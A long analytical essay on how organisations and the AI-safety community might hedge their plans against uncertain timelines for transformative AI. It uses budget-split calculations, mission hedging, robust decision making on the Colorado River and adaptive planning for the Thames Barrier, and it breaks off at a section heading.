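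If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the expected result is 2*p*√*x* + (1 − *p*)√(10 − *x*). The best split is the one where the last unit does equal good on both sides, which works out at

*x* = 40*p*² / (4*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

At a 30% chance of early arrival, the best *x* is 4.2. At 50% it is 8.

When the forecast rises from 30% to 50%, the ideal spending on early arrival almost doubles. Yet an organisation that keeps its old split can still expect 3.26, which is 8% less than the 3.54 from the best split. An organisation that had spent everything on late-arrival work and continues to do so can expect 1.58, a loss of 55%. The table gives the loss, as a share of the best attainable result, for four fixed plans.

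| Plan | 10% chance of early arrival | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on late arrival | 2% | 24% | 55% | 79% |
| 4.2 on early arrival | 12% | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 8 on early arrival | 37% | 8% | 0% | 3% |
| All on early arrival | 78% | 35% | 11% | 2% |

A hedge therefore reduces what an organisation loses by not reacting to new forecasts. Suppose that changing the split loses 10% of the attainable result through lost time and retraining. An organisation with 4.2 on early arrival should then leave its budget alone for any forecast between 12% and 53%, while one with everything on late arrival should move as soon as the chance of early arrival passes 19%. The hedged organisation would not have needed to react to most of the forecast revisions of the past two years, whereas the unhedged one has to follow every forecast closely and may still move too late.

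Forecasts still matter to an organisation that hedges. If the chance of early arrival is 70%, the organisation with 4.2 on early arrival achieves a fifth less than it could and should change course. If the chance drops to 10%, hedging does worse than not hedging.

### Why the square roots matter

The hedge gives up relatively little in this example because the first units spent on any kind of work do the most good. By moving 4.2 units to early-arrival work, the organisation loses 24% of what it could have achieved if AI comes late, but gets 65% of what it could have achieved if AI comes early.

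Now suppose returns are constant, so that early-arrival work yields 2*x* and late-arrival work yields 10 − *x*. Each unit is worth 2*p* on early arrival and 1 − *p* on late arrival, however many units have already been spent. The best plan is therefore to spend everything on one side, switching from late to early when the probability of early arrival passes one third. An organisation with a 33% forecast should spend everything on late arrival, and one with a 34% forecast should spend everything on early arrival. Keeping 4.2 units on early arrival gives an expected result 6% below the best attainable at a 30% forecast and 29% below it at 50%. Staying wholly on late arrival would lose 50% at a 50% forecast, so a planner who cared most about minimising regret might choose the split, but it never has the highest expected result.

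Real work usually falls somewhere in between. The first security engineer at an AI company probably achieves more than the fiftieth. In recruitment, where each recruit brings in others, the second million dollars may do as much as the first.

### Minimum scale and upkeep

A hedge can also be too small to work. Suppose that early-arrival work needs 5 units for staff, equipment and access to AI companies before it produces anything, and that the square root applies only to spending beyond that. At a 30% forecast, the best hedged plan is now worth 2.06 and spending everything on late arrival is worth 2.21, so the organisation shouldn't hedge. The jump also returns, with the best spending on early arrival going from 0 straight to 7.5 at a probability of one third. Spending 3 or 4 units would weaken the main programme and still produce nothing if AI does come early.

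A token effort is probably the most common way to waste a hedge, because it is easy to approve. A ministry that appoints one official to think about AI arriving early, but gives them no budget and no access to decisions, has probably spent little without becoming any better prepared.

A hedge against early arrival may have to stay in place for years, so its upkeep matters. Ord's 1 in 5 chance within five years is roughly 4% a year, so a team that costs 1 unit a year has to be worth about 25 units in the year it is needed. With a 45% chance, the average of Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts, the yearly risk is about 11% and the team has to be worth only 9 units. Plans, contacts and legal drafts are cheap to maintain, though they go out of date, while a full-time standby staff is expensive and tends to drift into other work.

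A hedge also has to work in the scenario it is meant for. A plan to hire fifty researchers once AI looks close does not protect against early arrival if hiring and training them takes eighteen months. Governments that buy vaccines before a pandemic face the same problem, since doses that arrive after the peak protect few people.

### Measures that undo each other

Splitting a budget between short and long timelines assumes that preparing for one doesn't affect preparation for the other. Ord's essay gives a possible exception, the limits the United States has placed on China's access to advanced chips since 2022. These help most if AI comes soon, while China is still behind. If AI comes in 2035, China will have had thirteen years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped it get ahead. Ord says the White House considered this when drafting the controls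 but was focused on shorter timelines.

Loud warnings about 2027 may win quick action but damage campaigners' credibility if what they warned of doesn't happen that year. Ord advises anyone who takes the late arrival of advanced AI seriously to be less willing to give such warnings, and less willing to compromise their values to please current company and government leaders.

In the budget example, suppose each unit spent on early arrival also cancels the effect of half a unit spent on late arrival. The best early-arrival spending at a 30% forecast then falls by about half, from 4.2 to 2.2 units. Hedging is still worthwhile, but a careful organisation would first look for early-arrival work that does less damage to its late-arrival work.

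### Investing in what you oppose

In Roth Tran's model, a foundation invests its endowment, a shock changes both the value of its investments and the size of the problem it fights, and the foundation then spends what it has. Mission hedging is worthwhile only if, when the problem gets worse, the shares the foundation holds do well and an extra dollar does more good.

Suppose an anti-smoking charity has $100 million, and its country is equally likely to have 1 million or 2 million smokers. Each million dollars of advertising persuades 0.1% of smokers to quit. If the charity keeps its money in an ordinary fund, it will have $100 million either way and persuade 100,000 or 200,000 people, an average of 150,000. With tobacco shares, it would have $50 million if smoking is low and $150 million if it is high. The average return is the same, but the charity would persuade 50,000 or 300,000 people,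 an average of 175,000. If each million dollars persuaded a fixed 1,500 people, however many smoked, both investments would average 150,000 and the shares would only add risk.

Mission hedging can also make sense when the harm gets worse at an increasing rate. Roth Tran's example is habitat loss, where destroying the last piece of a species' habitat does far more damage than destroying the first. A foundation has to weigh these gains against lower expected returns, the risk of holding too much of one company, and the feelings of its donors and staff. Roth Tran stresses in AEA's *Mission insurance* (2019) that the strategy suits only foundations with a specific cause. A university, whose aims have little to do with the climate, could still be right to sell its oil shares.

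The AI equivalent would be a safety funder that buys shares in AI companies, expecting them to rise sharply if transformative AI comes early. The second condition may not hold, because it isn't clear that money does more good in that case. If Forethought is right that very large sums would be hard to spend well by the end of 2027, the hedge would pay out when there was least time to spend the proceeds. Shares also rise mostly on news that investors didn't expect, so a funder who buys after the market has come to expect early AI may gain little when it arrives.

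Much of the money for AI safety is already in this position, though nobody designed it as a hedge. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports an estimate that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. That money would come from equity in the companies whose systems many of the grantees examine. TNW argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for scrutinising AI will shrink just as the case for scrutiny gets stronger.

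How much a fall in AI shares matters to a safety funder depends on why they fall. If AI progress has stalled, safety work is less urgent and the lost funding matters less. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, collected comments on the risk of an 80% fall in the leading companies' valuations or revenue within two years. One commenter quoted an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that the fall might not matter much, because funding would be worth far less in that world. But Chen also mentions that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival, in which case its shares would collapse while the danger stayed the same or grew. A funder worried about that case needs some money outside AI.

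Holding AI shares can also create a conflict of interest. In late 2026, Ariel_ argued in *Ariels Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, that people in AI safety, or at least in policy, should keep no more than 10% to 20% of their wealth in AI, because a coordinated pause might cause a financial crash and they shouldn't have a personal stake in whether the pause happens. A former employee of Canada's energy regulator, which bans its staff from investing directly in oil and gas, replied that they had avoided AI shares since 2022 and that this had probably cost them a lot of money. The objection seems strongest for officials and for campaigners who want a pause, and weakest for an endowment whose managers have no say in policy.

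### A hedged community of specialists

Most individuals can't split their time between two kinds of work and still reach the minimum useful scale in each. A person who spends two days a week on AI monitoring and three on building a research field in another country has to learn two subjects and will probably be mediocre at both. A community can hedge while each member works full-time on one subject. Using the calculation from the split-budget example, a community of 100 people that gives early arrival a 30% chance would assign 42 to early-arrival work and 58 to late-arrival work.

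At that split, one more person would do equal good on either side, so people should choose based on their skills and where they already work. Ord recommends much the same. Somebody should prepare for each plausible period, but not every individual needs to hedge. People with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it because AI might arrive first.

A community can hedge this way only if its members take account of what others are doing. One person's work barely changes the total, so returns look constant to each of them. If everyone multiplies the same forecast by the same leverage and ignores the rest of the community, they will all switch at the one-third threshold. When the forecast goes from 32% to 35%, all 100 people will move to early-arrival work, though the best split changes by only about seven. Each of them can give a sensible reason for moving, but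 together they turn a hedged community into a bet on early arrival. It makes more sense for each person to ask which side has too few people. If 80 of the 100 were already on early-arrival work and the chance of early arrival was still 30%, the next person would do more than twice as much good on late-arrival work.

Disagreement about timelines helps the field hedge, because people who share Kokotajlo's forecast will choose different work from people who share Erdil's without anyone assigning it. But someone who thinks AI is forty years away has less reason to join the field, so the field will probably lean towards work that assumes AI will arrive early. Large funders can correct this more easily than individuals can, since they see more of the field and can pay for whatever it lacks.

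### Does the safety community lean too far towards early arrival?

Although Ord wants governments to prepare more for early AI, he thinks people already working on AI safety are hedging strongly against it, and may even be betting on it. He isn't sure, because it's hard to see the whole range of their work. But he notices many more pleas for work suited to very short timelines than to long ones, and suspects that safety workers underrate projects needing five years or more.

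Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the theory of AI alignment, has made a stronger version of the complaint for longer. In his 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he urged people to work on what would help if AGI came in 20 or 50 years, as well as in the next ten. In a later comment on the essay, he still called the field's portfolio "out-of-whack". Ord and Benson-Tilsen don't mean quite the same thing by "late", though, so a project meant to produce results in 2034 would address Ord's complaint but do little for Benson-Tilsen's.

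Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's complaint also depends more on his forecast. He debated that forecast with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, after *AI 2027* appeared. Benson-Tilsen argued that a very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas that nobody has yet, and that AI's success on familiar tasks is poor evidence that it will soon manage truly novel ones. Demski gave about a 50% chance of rapid, open-ended self-improvement by 2029. He argued that developers had already overcome two apparent limits, with chat training in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, and that AI only needs to get better at AI research for its other abilities to follow.

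Events since then, such as AI's results in mathematics and the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, favour Demski. Benson-Tilsen had said that his forecast would shorten substantially if a model produced new concepts at about the rate and quality of a human scientist, and proving other people's conjectures doesn't quite meet that condition. But his practical conclusion doesn't depend on his forecast, because even at Demski's 50%, a fifth of the money in the split-budget example still goes to late-arrival work.

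Demski also admitted that his median changed with his last conversation. It was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen and a few years away after he talked to Kokotajlo. Someone whose median shifts like this would do better to pick a specialism and keep it than to act on the current median.

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, also disagrees with Ord. He agrees that people should spread their forecasts over many years, but he doesn't think the community is hedging well against early arrival, because much of its work wouldn't produce results in time. He had given his reasoning earlier, in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens 2025). Even if researchers learn to make AI do what its developers intend, he argues, there would still be dangers such as misuse, permanent mass unemployment, the mistreatment of AI systems and serious moral error. He says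 people mostly respond to these problems by writing research agendas, though some of the problems resemble philosophical questions that have seen little progress in 300 years, and failing at any one of them could be catastrophic. He argues that if transformative AI comes within ten years, research won't solve them, and the best response is to pause AI development. He had seen almost no reports on these problems that discussed how anyone would solve them if AI came early.

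Dickens holds that a hedge must help in the bad case, and he is right that many projects look like preparation for early arrival only because the people on them expect it. Counting the people who expect early AI would therefore overstate how much hedging is being done. But his own remedy, campaigning for a pause, may fail the same test. If AI arrives in 2027, a campaign that needs until 2030 to win an international agreement is as late as the research. Dickens doubts that a pause is achievable, but has even stronger doubts about the alternatives. One commenter, who studies inequality and power concentration, wanted a global pause but had no idea how to help bring one about, whereas they had some idea how to help with inequality. For that person, specialising in research is a reasonable choice even if Dickens is right about the community as a whole.

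The split-budget example gives a rough idea of how much hedging can save. The best amount to spend on early arrival is 2 of the 10 units under Ord's 1 in 5 chance of early arrival, and 7.3 under the 45% average of Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts. A community that chose the best split for one forecast when the other was right would lose about 15% of what it could achieve, while one that spent 4.6 units on early arrival would lose 4% in either case. A government that prepared only for late arrival would lose 11% if Ord's forecast was right and 48% if the average was.

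Nobody knows the community's actual split, but the loss grows quickly as the share spent on early arrival nears 100%. If Ord is right about the odds, a community that spends 9 of its 10 units of money on early arrival loses 29%, and one that spends all 10 there loses 55%. The second community could recover almost half of its loss by moving one unit to late-arrival work.

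## What makes a plan robust when nobody agrees on the odds?

To split a budget sensibly between early-arrival and late-arrival work, an organisation needs a probability of early arrival. A board whose members trust different forecasters may not agree on one. If it averaged their estimates, it would be acting on a number that no member believes.

A fire insurer doesn't know which houses will burn, but it has good records of how many do. There are no such records for the arrival of transformative AI. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a book from the policy research organisation RAND, calls this kind of situation deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes.

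Any one of these is enough, and arguments about AI timelines involve all of them. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how AI progress works, and therefore about the odds. Greenblatt and Forethought partly disagree about which outcomes matter most.

### From war games to policy

In the early 1980s, RAND's analysts were arguing about computer simulations of war. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Britain sent a force on a voyage of about two months. The sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war before the force arrived. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

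Bankes later suggested running such models many times under different assumptions to see how a plan does in each run. An analyst in 1982 could have looked for a mix of ships that did well across many plausible battles, without knowing which one the British would fight.

Lempert and colleagues applied this to long-term policy. They recommended testing plans against hundreds to millions of futures and choosing ones that do reasonably well in most of them, rather than the best plan for the most likely future. They also recommended that people work closely with computers, because people are good at inventing plans but also at ignoring inconvenient facts. They tested the approach on global sustainable development and found that none of the fixed strategies they tried was robust.

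### How Robust Decision Making works

A method called Robust Decision Making grew out of this. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that its purpose is to produce better decisions rather than better predictions.

The decision-makers first list their goals, the actions open to them and the things they are unsure about. Analysts build a model that connects the three, then run each proposed plan through it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, often starting with the plan already in force.

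Next they look for what the failures have in common. An algorithm searches for a short description, such as a drought of a certain length and severity, that separates the futures where the plan meets its goals from those where it doesn't. The decision-makers can then ask whether that condition is likely enough to worry about, which is usually easier than forecasting everything. They revise the plan to cope with it, run the new version through the same futures, compare what the extra protection costs, and choose a plan themselves.

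The split-budget example can be worked out this way by hand. An even split spends 5 of the 10 units on each kind of work, and we can say it succeeds if its expected result is within 10% of the best attainable. The planners disagree about the probability of early arrival and about how much more early-arrival work achieves if AI comes early than the same spending on late-arrival work achieves if AI comes late. (The example assumed twice as much.) The even split succeeds whenever the odds of early arrival (its probability divided by that of late arrival), multiplied by this advantage, are between about 0.35 and 2.9.

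At Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, the answer is 0.5, and at the 45% average of Kokotajlo and Erdil it is 1.6, so the even split works in both cases. At 70% it is 4.7, and the plan spends too little on early arrival. People who disagree about both the forecast and the advantage can still agree on the even split if all their answers fall within the range. If an answer falls outside it, that is the one they need to argue about.

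### Choosing by regret

That calculation still asked each planner for a probability. Planners who won't give one can compare regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. With the same 10 units, the figures are:

| Plan | Result if AI is early | Result if AI is late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
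| All on early-arrival work | 6.32 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| All on late-arrival work | 0 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 0 | 6.32 |
| Even split | 4.47 | 2.24 | 1.85 | 0.93 | 1.85 |

A common rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the even split. The rule is called minimax regret and is usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage.

The ranking changes if we add a windfall future, in which AI comes late and late-arrival work is worth eight times as much, perhaps because the researchers it trained went on to train many others. In that future, spending everything on late-arrival work would yield 25.30 and the even split 17.89, so the split's largest regret rises to 7.41. The all-late plan's largest regret is still 6.32, which makes it the better choice by this measure.

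The minimax regret calculation doesn't use the windfall's probability, so someone following it would switch from the even split to the all-late plan even if the windfall had a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who gave early arrival a 30% chance and wanted the highest expected result would switch only if the windfall were at least 11% likely.

Allowing more plans makes the response less extreme. If the planner can choose any split, the windfall lowers the minimax-regret allocation to early-arrival work from 6.4 units to 2.4, rather than to zero. But adding a plan that nobody would choose can also change which plan wins. Suppose that, with the original two futures, the planner could also pick a reckless scheme worth 9 if AI comes early and −20 if it comes late. The scheme raises the best possible result for early arrival to 9, so the even split's largest regret becomes 4.53. The all-early plan's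 largest regret is still 3.16, so that plan now wins.

For these reasons, analysts who use Robust Decision Making often prefer to count the futures in which a plan does acceptably. If a regret below 2 is acceptable, the even split and the all-late plan each pass in two of the three futures, with the windfall included. One extreme future can no longer decide the result by itself, but the result now depends on how many futures of each kind the analyst includes. The all-early plan would look excellent if the analyst included ten versions of early arrival and one of late.

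### The Colorado River

The best-documented test of the method comes from the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. A 1922 compact divides 15 million acre-feet a year among the states, and a 1944 treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres, enough to cover an acre with a foot of water.) The river often carries less than the combined total, so its users depend on two huge reservoirs, Lake Powell and, downstream, Lake Mead.

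In 2010 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the reservoirs, began a study of the next fifty years. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) gives several reasons for treating the basin as deeply uncertain, including an unexpectedly long and severe drought, widely varying projections of flow and demand, and users with different priorities. RAND first tried Robust Decision Making for the Bureau, which then used it in the study.

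The analysts built 23,508 futures by combining possible river flows with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operations. They took the flows from measurements, evidence about older climates and climate models. In each future, the Bureau's planning model simulated the river month by month to 2060. The main goals included keeping Lake Mead's surface above 1,000 feet and having the upper states pass at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the lower states, averaged over ten years.

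Existing management missed these goals in many futures. The lower states were vulnerable when the long-term average flow was under 15 million acre-feet a year and the river also went through an eight-year drought averaging under 13 million. Such conditions had occurred before. The upper states were vulnerable to steadily declining flows, which appeared only in projections of the future climate.

The study then compared four packages of measures such as conservation, reuse and desalination. Each package would add measures only when the reservoirs or recent flows fell below set levels. One package focused on reliability and another on the environment. An inclusive package contained every measure in either, and a common package contained only the measures in both. In futures with declining supply, the reliability and inclusive packages left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years and cost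 $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year.

Here the analysts measured regret as the extra water supply the system would have needed to hold Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Carrying on as before did badly in dry futures, while building everything at once did badly in wet ones. The packages that grew as needed did better across the range, though they still led to too little building in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

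Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, reported that saving water in cities and on farms and desalinating groundwater consistently helped. Ocean desalination and underground water storage could be added if conditions turned out worse. In follow-up work in 2015, Bloom warned that if the chance of a severe decline in flow reached about 30%, everything the study had considered would probably be too little, and the region would need bigger changes, such as water markets and new pricing.

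The analysts identified the right danger. From 2012 to 2021 the river averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year, well below the drought level they had found dangerous. Those were the driest ten years on record.

### What the river's managers did next

The states and the Bureau went ahead with some of the conservation measures, but the reservoirs kept falling. The Bureau also funded several studies that used the method, then used it to develop replacements for the 2007 operating rules, which expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) (DMDU stands for "decision making under deep uncertainty") describes how analysts tested each set of proposed rules in 1,200 futures running to 2060, made by combining 400 river-flow sequences with three starting reservoir levels. They scored robustness as the percentage of futures in which the rules met a goal, such as keeping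 Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month.

They also looked for the conditions that would make each set of rules fail. Under the Supply Driven proposal, Lake Powell would probably drop below 3,500 feet if any ten-year period averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The worst decade on record averaged 11.8 million, so the proposal would probably fail unless the future were wetter than the recent past.

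The Bureau ran more than 100 such analyses covering 17 resources, including hydropower, fish and air quality. It also put a simplified version online, where 791 people had registered by November 2025 and designed 356 strategies. Some of this work shaped the official proposals. In comments on the draft, Audubon (2026) and other conservation groups welcomed the approach because it didn't assume the river would soon recover.

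The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), published in July, reports that the states still had not agreed on long-term rules after four years of negotiation. The Bureau had meant to adopt rules for about twenty years, but it proposed a ten-year framework with new rules every two years, within limits on how much the government could cut deliveries. It conceded that even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures. The Interior Department (2026) adopted the framework and the rules for 2027 and 2028 on 21 August. *Feds impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows* (von Kaenel, 2026) reports that the immediate burden fell on the lower states, which may lead to a legal fight between states.

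We can't fairly blame the method for the low reservoirs, because the Bureau might have chosen worse rules without it, and there is no way to check. But supporters hope the method will help people who can't agree on a forecast agree on a decision, and that didn't happen here. The states' dispute was largely about who should give up water, which a plan's robustness score doesn't settle. Even the framework's flexibility, which looks like a textbook application of the method, came partly from the failure to agree on a longer-term plan.

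### Does the method hide the probabilities?

Critics say that analysts who refuse to state probabilities use them anyway. A manager who treats a plan's success in 70% of 1,200 futures as a reason to adopt it is in effect giving every future the same weight.

The Bureau avoids ordinary risk percentages because they change a great deal with the set of futures used to calculate them. It uses robustness scores only to rank proposals, not to estimate how likely they are to succeed. That helps, but a ranking can also change if the analyst includes more wet futures and fewer dry ones. The search for failure conditions is easier to defend, because the finding that Supply Driven fails in a decade drier than 11.9 million acre-feet a year doesn't depend on how likely such a decade is.

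Someone still has to judge the likelihood, as the managers did when they compared that figure with the worst decade on record. But they can wait until they know which probabilities matter, and the judgement may only have to be rough. In the budget example, the even split has the highest expected result of the three plans for any chance of early arrival between 17% and 55%. A board that can't agree on a forecast might still agree that the chance falls within that range.

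### Are robust plans too timid?

Another complaint is that a plan meant to be acceptable in every scenario will be mediocre in all of them. If the chance of early arrival is really 80%, the even split achieves a fifth less than spending everything on early-arrival work. A planner who ignores good evidence to keep the plan robust wastes money.

How far this applies depends on the decision rule. Someone who looks only at each plan's worst result will choose the even split with or without the windfall, because each of the other two plans yields nothing in at least one future. Regret also counts missed opportunities, so adding the windfall led minimax regret to choose the all-late plan, which is not a cautious choice. The greater danger with minimax regret is that an extreme future nobody believes in will dominate the decision.

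*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists a common mistake: choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than one that maximises impact. Ord may partly mean regret in the everyday sense, such as the fear of looking foolish, but the point also applies to calculated regret. The aim is to do as much good as possible, and a plan with a small worst-case regret may do less good on average.

Ord isn't against robustness, though. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises his advice as a portfolio of work that holds up whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040. This is consistent with maximising expected value, because someone with a forecast as broad as Ord's, and work with diminishing returns, will maximise it by spreading their effort. Ord can do this because he has a forecast he is willing to act on. His approach seems better for a funder with a single decision-maker, while Robust Decision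 Making has more to offer a government department or a coalition of funders, whose members would each write down a different forecast.

### Has anyone tried it on AI?

Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that analysis built on predictions can undermine trust when the predictions fail, and that testing plans against many futures, together with the people affected, could repair relations between experts, decision-makers and the public. The worry about trust fits the reception of *AI 2027* well. The Colorado River case gives only mixed support for the hope of repair, because the Bureau reports better working relationships between its partners but the states still disagree.

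Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply the idea of deep uncertainty to AI in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They recommend that regulators be able to act early and on a large scale, that rules change as conditions do, and that thresholds for intervention account for harms that spread from one system to another. They also argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time. For example, closing a border does much more good before an epidemic has spread than after. They did not test these principles by running policies through simulated futures.

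One proposal is to simulate governments, AI companies and users as separate actors to see how different rules work out. Another is to build a shared model that policy groups could adapt. It would cover thousands of possible futures that differ in, for example, whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, whether the chip factories there survive, and whether the United States has stockpiled chips. But groups that share a model might all make the same mistake. No one appears to have carried out a full Robust Decision Making study of AI policy or AI timelines.

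The main obstacle is modelling how a new law or another $10 million of safety research changes the risk from AI. The Bureau had long records of the river's flow and a simulator it already used for planning, but nothing comparable exists for these effects. Supporters can reply that the model only has to generate plausible futures. An early climate study used a model with thirty uncertain inputs and kept only the futures that reproduced the world's economic and energy history from 1950 to 2000. The 1,611 that remained differed by up to ten times in their emissions by the middle of this century. An AI version could require every simulated future to match METR's measurements so far. That would rule out some futures, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil, which is about what comes next.

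Time is another obstacle. More than three years passed between the Bureau's first training webinars, in May 2023, and the government's adoption of new rules in August 2026. A planner who takes the AI Futures Project's November dates seriously doesn't have that long. They could still put three or four plans and a dozen futures in a spreadsheet, and ask people who disagree about timelines to choose the futures.

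## How can a plan respond to evidence without chasing forecasts?

On the Colorado River, the packages that added measures as the reservoirs fell did better than carrying on as before or building everything at once. Adaptive planning applies the same idea more widely by having planners write down in advance which observations will change the plan, and how.

Dutch water planners developed one of the best-known versions of this approach because their forecasts kept changing. In 2006 the Netherlands published new national climate scenarios, and officials had to update the plans based on the old ones. The planners then asked what conditions would make each flood defence fail, and used the scenarios only to estimate when those conditions might arrive.

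### Measures with a sell-by date

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, turned this into a general method. Its central idea is the adaptation tipping point, the condition at which a measure no longer meets its objective. A dyke built for half a metre of sea-level rise reaches its tipping point at half a metre, whether that happens in 2060 or 2110. The date, which they call the sell-by date, depends on the scenario. They say a rough estimate of this date is enough, for example 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

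The planners then draw a map, similar to a metro map, of the measures that could follow each one. In one example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four measures could replace it. Measures A and D would work for the next hundred years in every scenario. B would last about five years before the planners had to switch again. C would last the full hundred years in all but one scenario. A planner might still choose C if it were much cheaper than A, since the map would show in advance when to switch to another measure.

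Planners decide when to change a plan by watching signposts, which are quantities that show whether the plan is still working. They prepare actions in advance but take each one only when a signpost reaches a set level, called a trigger. The action may be a small correction, or a reassessment of the whole plan if its main assumptions have clearly failed.

A funder that reallocates money based on forecasts treats a new estimate of the date as a reason to move money. Suppose instead that at the end of 2025 a funder had decided to expand its work on monitoring AI agents once AI could do tasks that take a skilled person 60 hours. It would have kept checking the length of tasks AI could do, without cutting the monitoring work in February 2026, when Jurkovic's median moved two years later, or rushing to expand it in November, when the median moved earlier again.

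### The Thames

London has followed a plan of this kind since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, works with 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and smaller barriers. Together they protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years.

The agency closes the Barrier when a coming tide would overtop the walls upstream. As the sea rises, the agency will have to close it more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes a failure more likely. The agency has set the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. The upstream walls have to be raised before closures reach that limit, because higher walls let the Barrier stay open on more tides.

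The agency watches ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, Barrier closures, and the number of people and properties at risk. It checks them every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. The first full review led to an update in April 2023. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) lists the old and new building deadlines, and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* also describes the change to the decision date.

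| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace or upgrade the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the new or upgraded Barrier working, and raise downstream defences again | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2100 |

In 2012 the agency favoured either upgrading the Barrier or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach. The review found that the options had become more similar in their costs and benefits, so the agency kept them all open, including flood storage and a barrier at Gravesend Reach. It will reassess them by 2030.

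The decision date moved ten years earlier, but the Barrier's completion date didn't change. The agency had decided that planning and approval would take longer than it first allowed, so the time between decision and completion grew from 20 years to 30. It also raised the planning time for the downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15, so planning for the 2040 deadline has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of by 2035. Neither change required a new sea-level forecast.

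### Did the adaptation work?

Some signposts were easy to interpret. Sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. This was close to the original plan's projection.

Barrier closures, the indicator most closely tied to the limit, were much harder to interpret. Only eight years between 1982 and 2020 had more than five closures. There were 24 in 2000–01, 20 in 2002–03 and 50 in 2013–14, but the Environment Agency found no statistically significant increase. It also found that 93% of the river flows it analysed had increased over thirty years, but it couldn't tell whether this was a lasting change or natural variation.

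So the closures didn't trigger the earlier deadline for the upstream walls. The review said that deadline might have to move because the agency had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and had corrected its estimate of present-day spring tides upwards. The higher projection is a new forecast, so the Thames plan is less independent of forecasts than the theory suggests. Still, the agency kept the same measures, in the same order, and the same planned heights for the defences. It changed only the dates by which the defences must reach those heights. An organisation loses much less by changing dates in this way than by dropping one programme for another whenever a median forecast moves.

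The plan hasn't yet faced the conditions it was written for, and its results can't be compared with those of a fixed plan for London. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing earlier researchers who argued that watching a single plan over time can't prove that a planning method works. Their own evidence came from applying the method to the Rhine Delta on paper.

Some people think the agency is still too slow. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* quotes a critic who finds it really concerning that the Barrier could again need 50 closures in a year, which it wasn't designed for. The agency replied that it might decide on the Barrier's future before 2040. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, an expert is fairly confident that the Barrier can last until 2050 or 2060, provided the agency stops using it against river floods, forecasts tides better and raises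 London's defences. With a 30-year lead time, the decision would be due in 2030 if the Barrier could last only until 2060, and was due in 2020 if it could last only until 2050.

Monitoring is probably a small part of the cost. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the work will cost about £16.2 billion between 2023 and 2100, and says that teams to monitor and update the plan are also needed. If those teams cost £5 million a year (an invented figure), they would add less than 3% to the total. Their monitoring has already been useful, showing that the share of defences in the required condition fell from 98.6% to 97.5% in five years, just below the 98% target. The agency gives faster deterioration as one reason the plan's estimated cost has risen by about half since 2012.

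Monitoring AI costs more than monitoring sea level, relative to the budgets of the people who do it. The sea-level record at Southend goes back to 1911, but AI tests need harder tasks every few months to stay useful. Measuring how long a task takes requires paying skilled people to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

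### How early a trigger must fire

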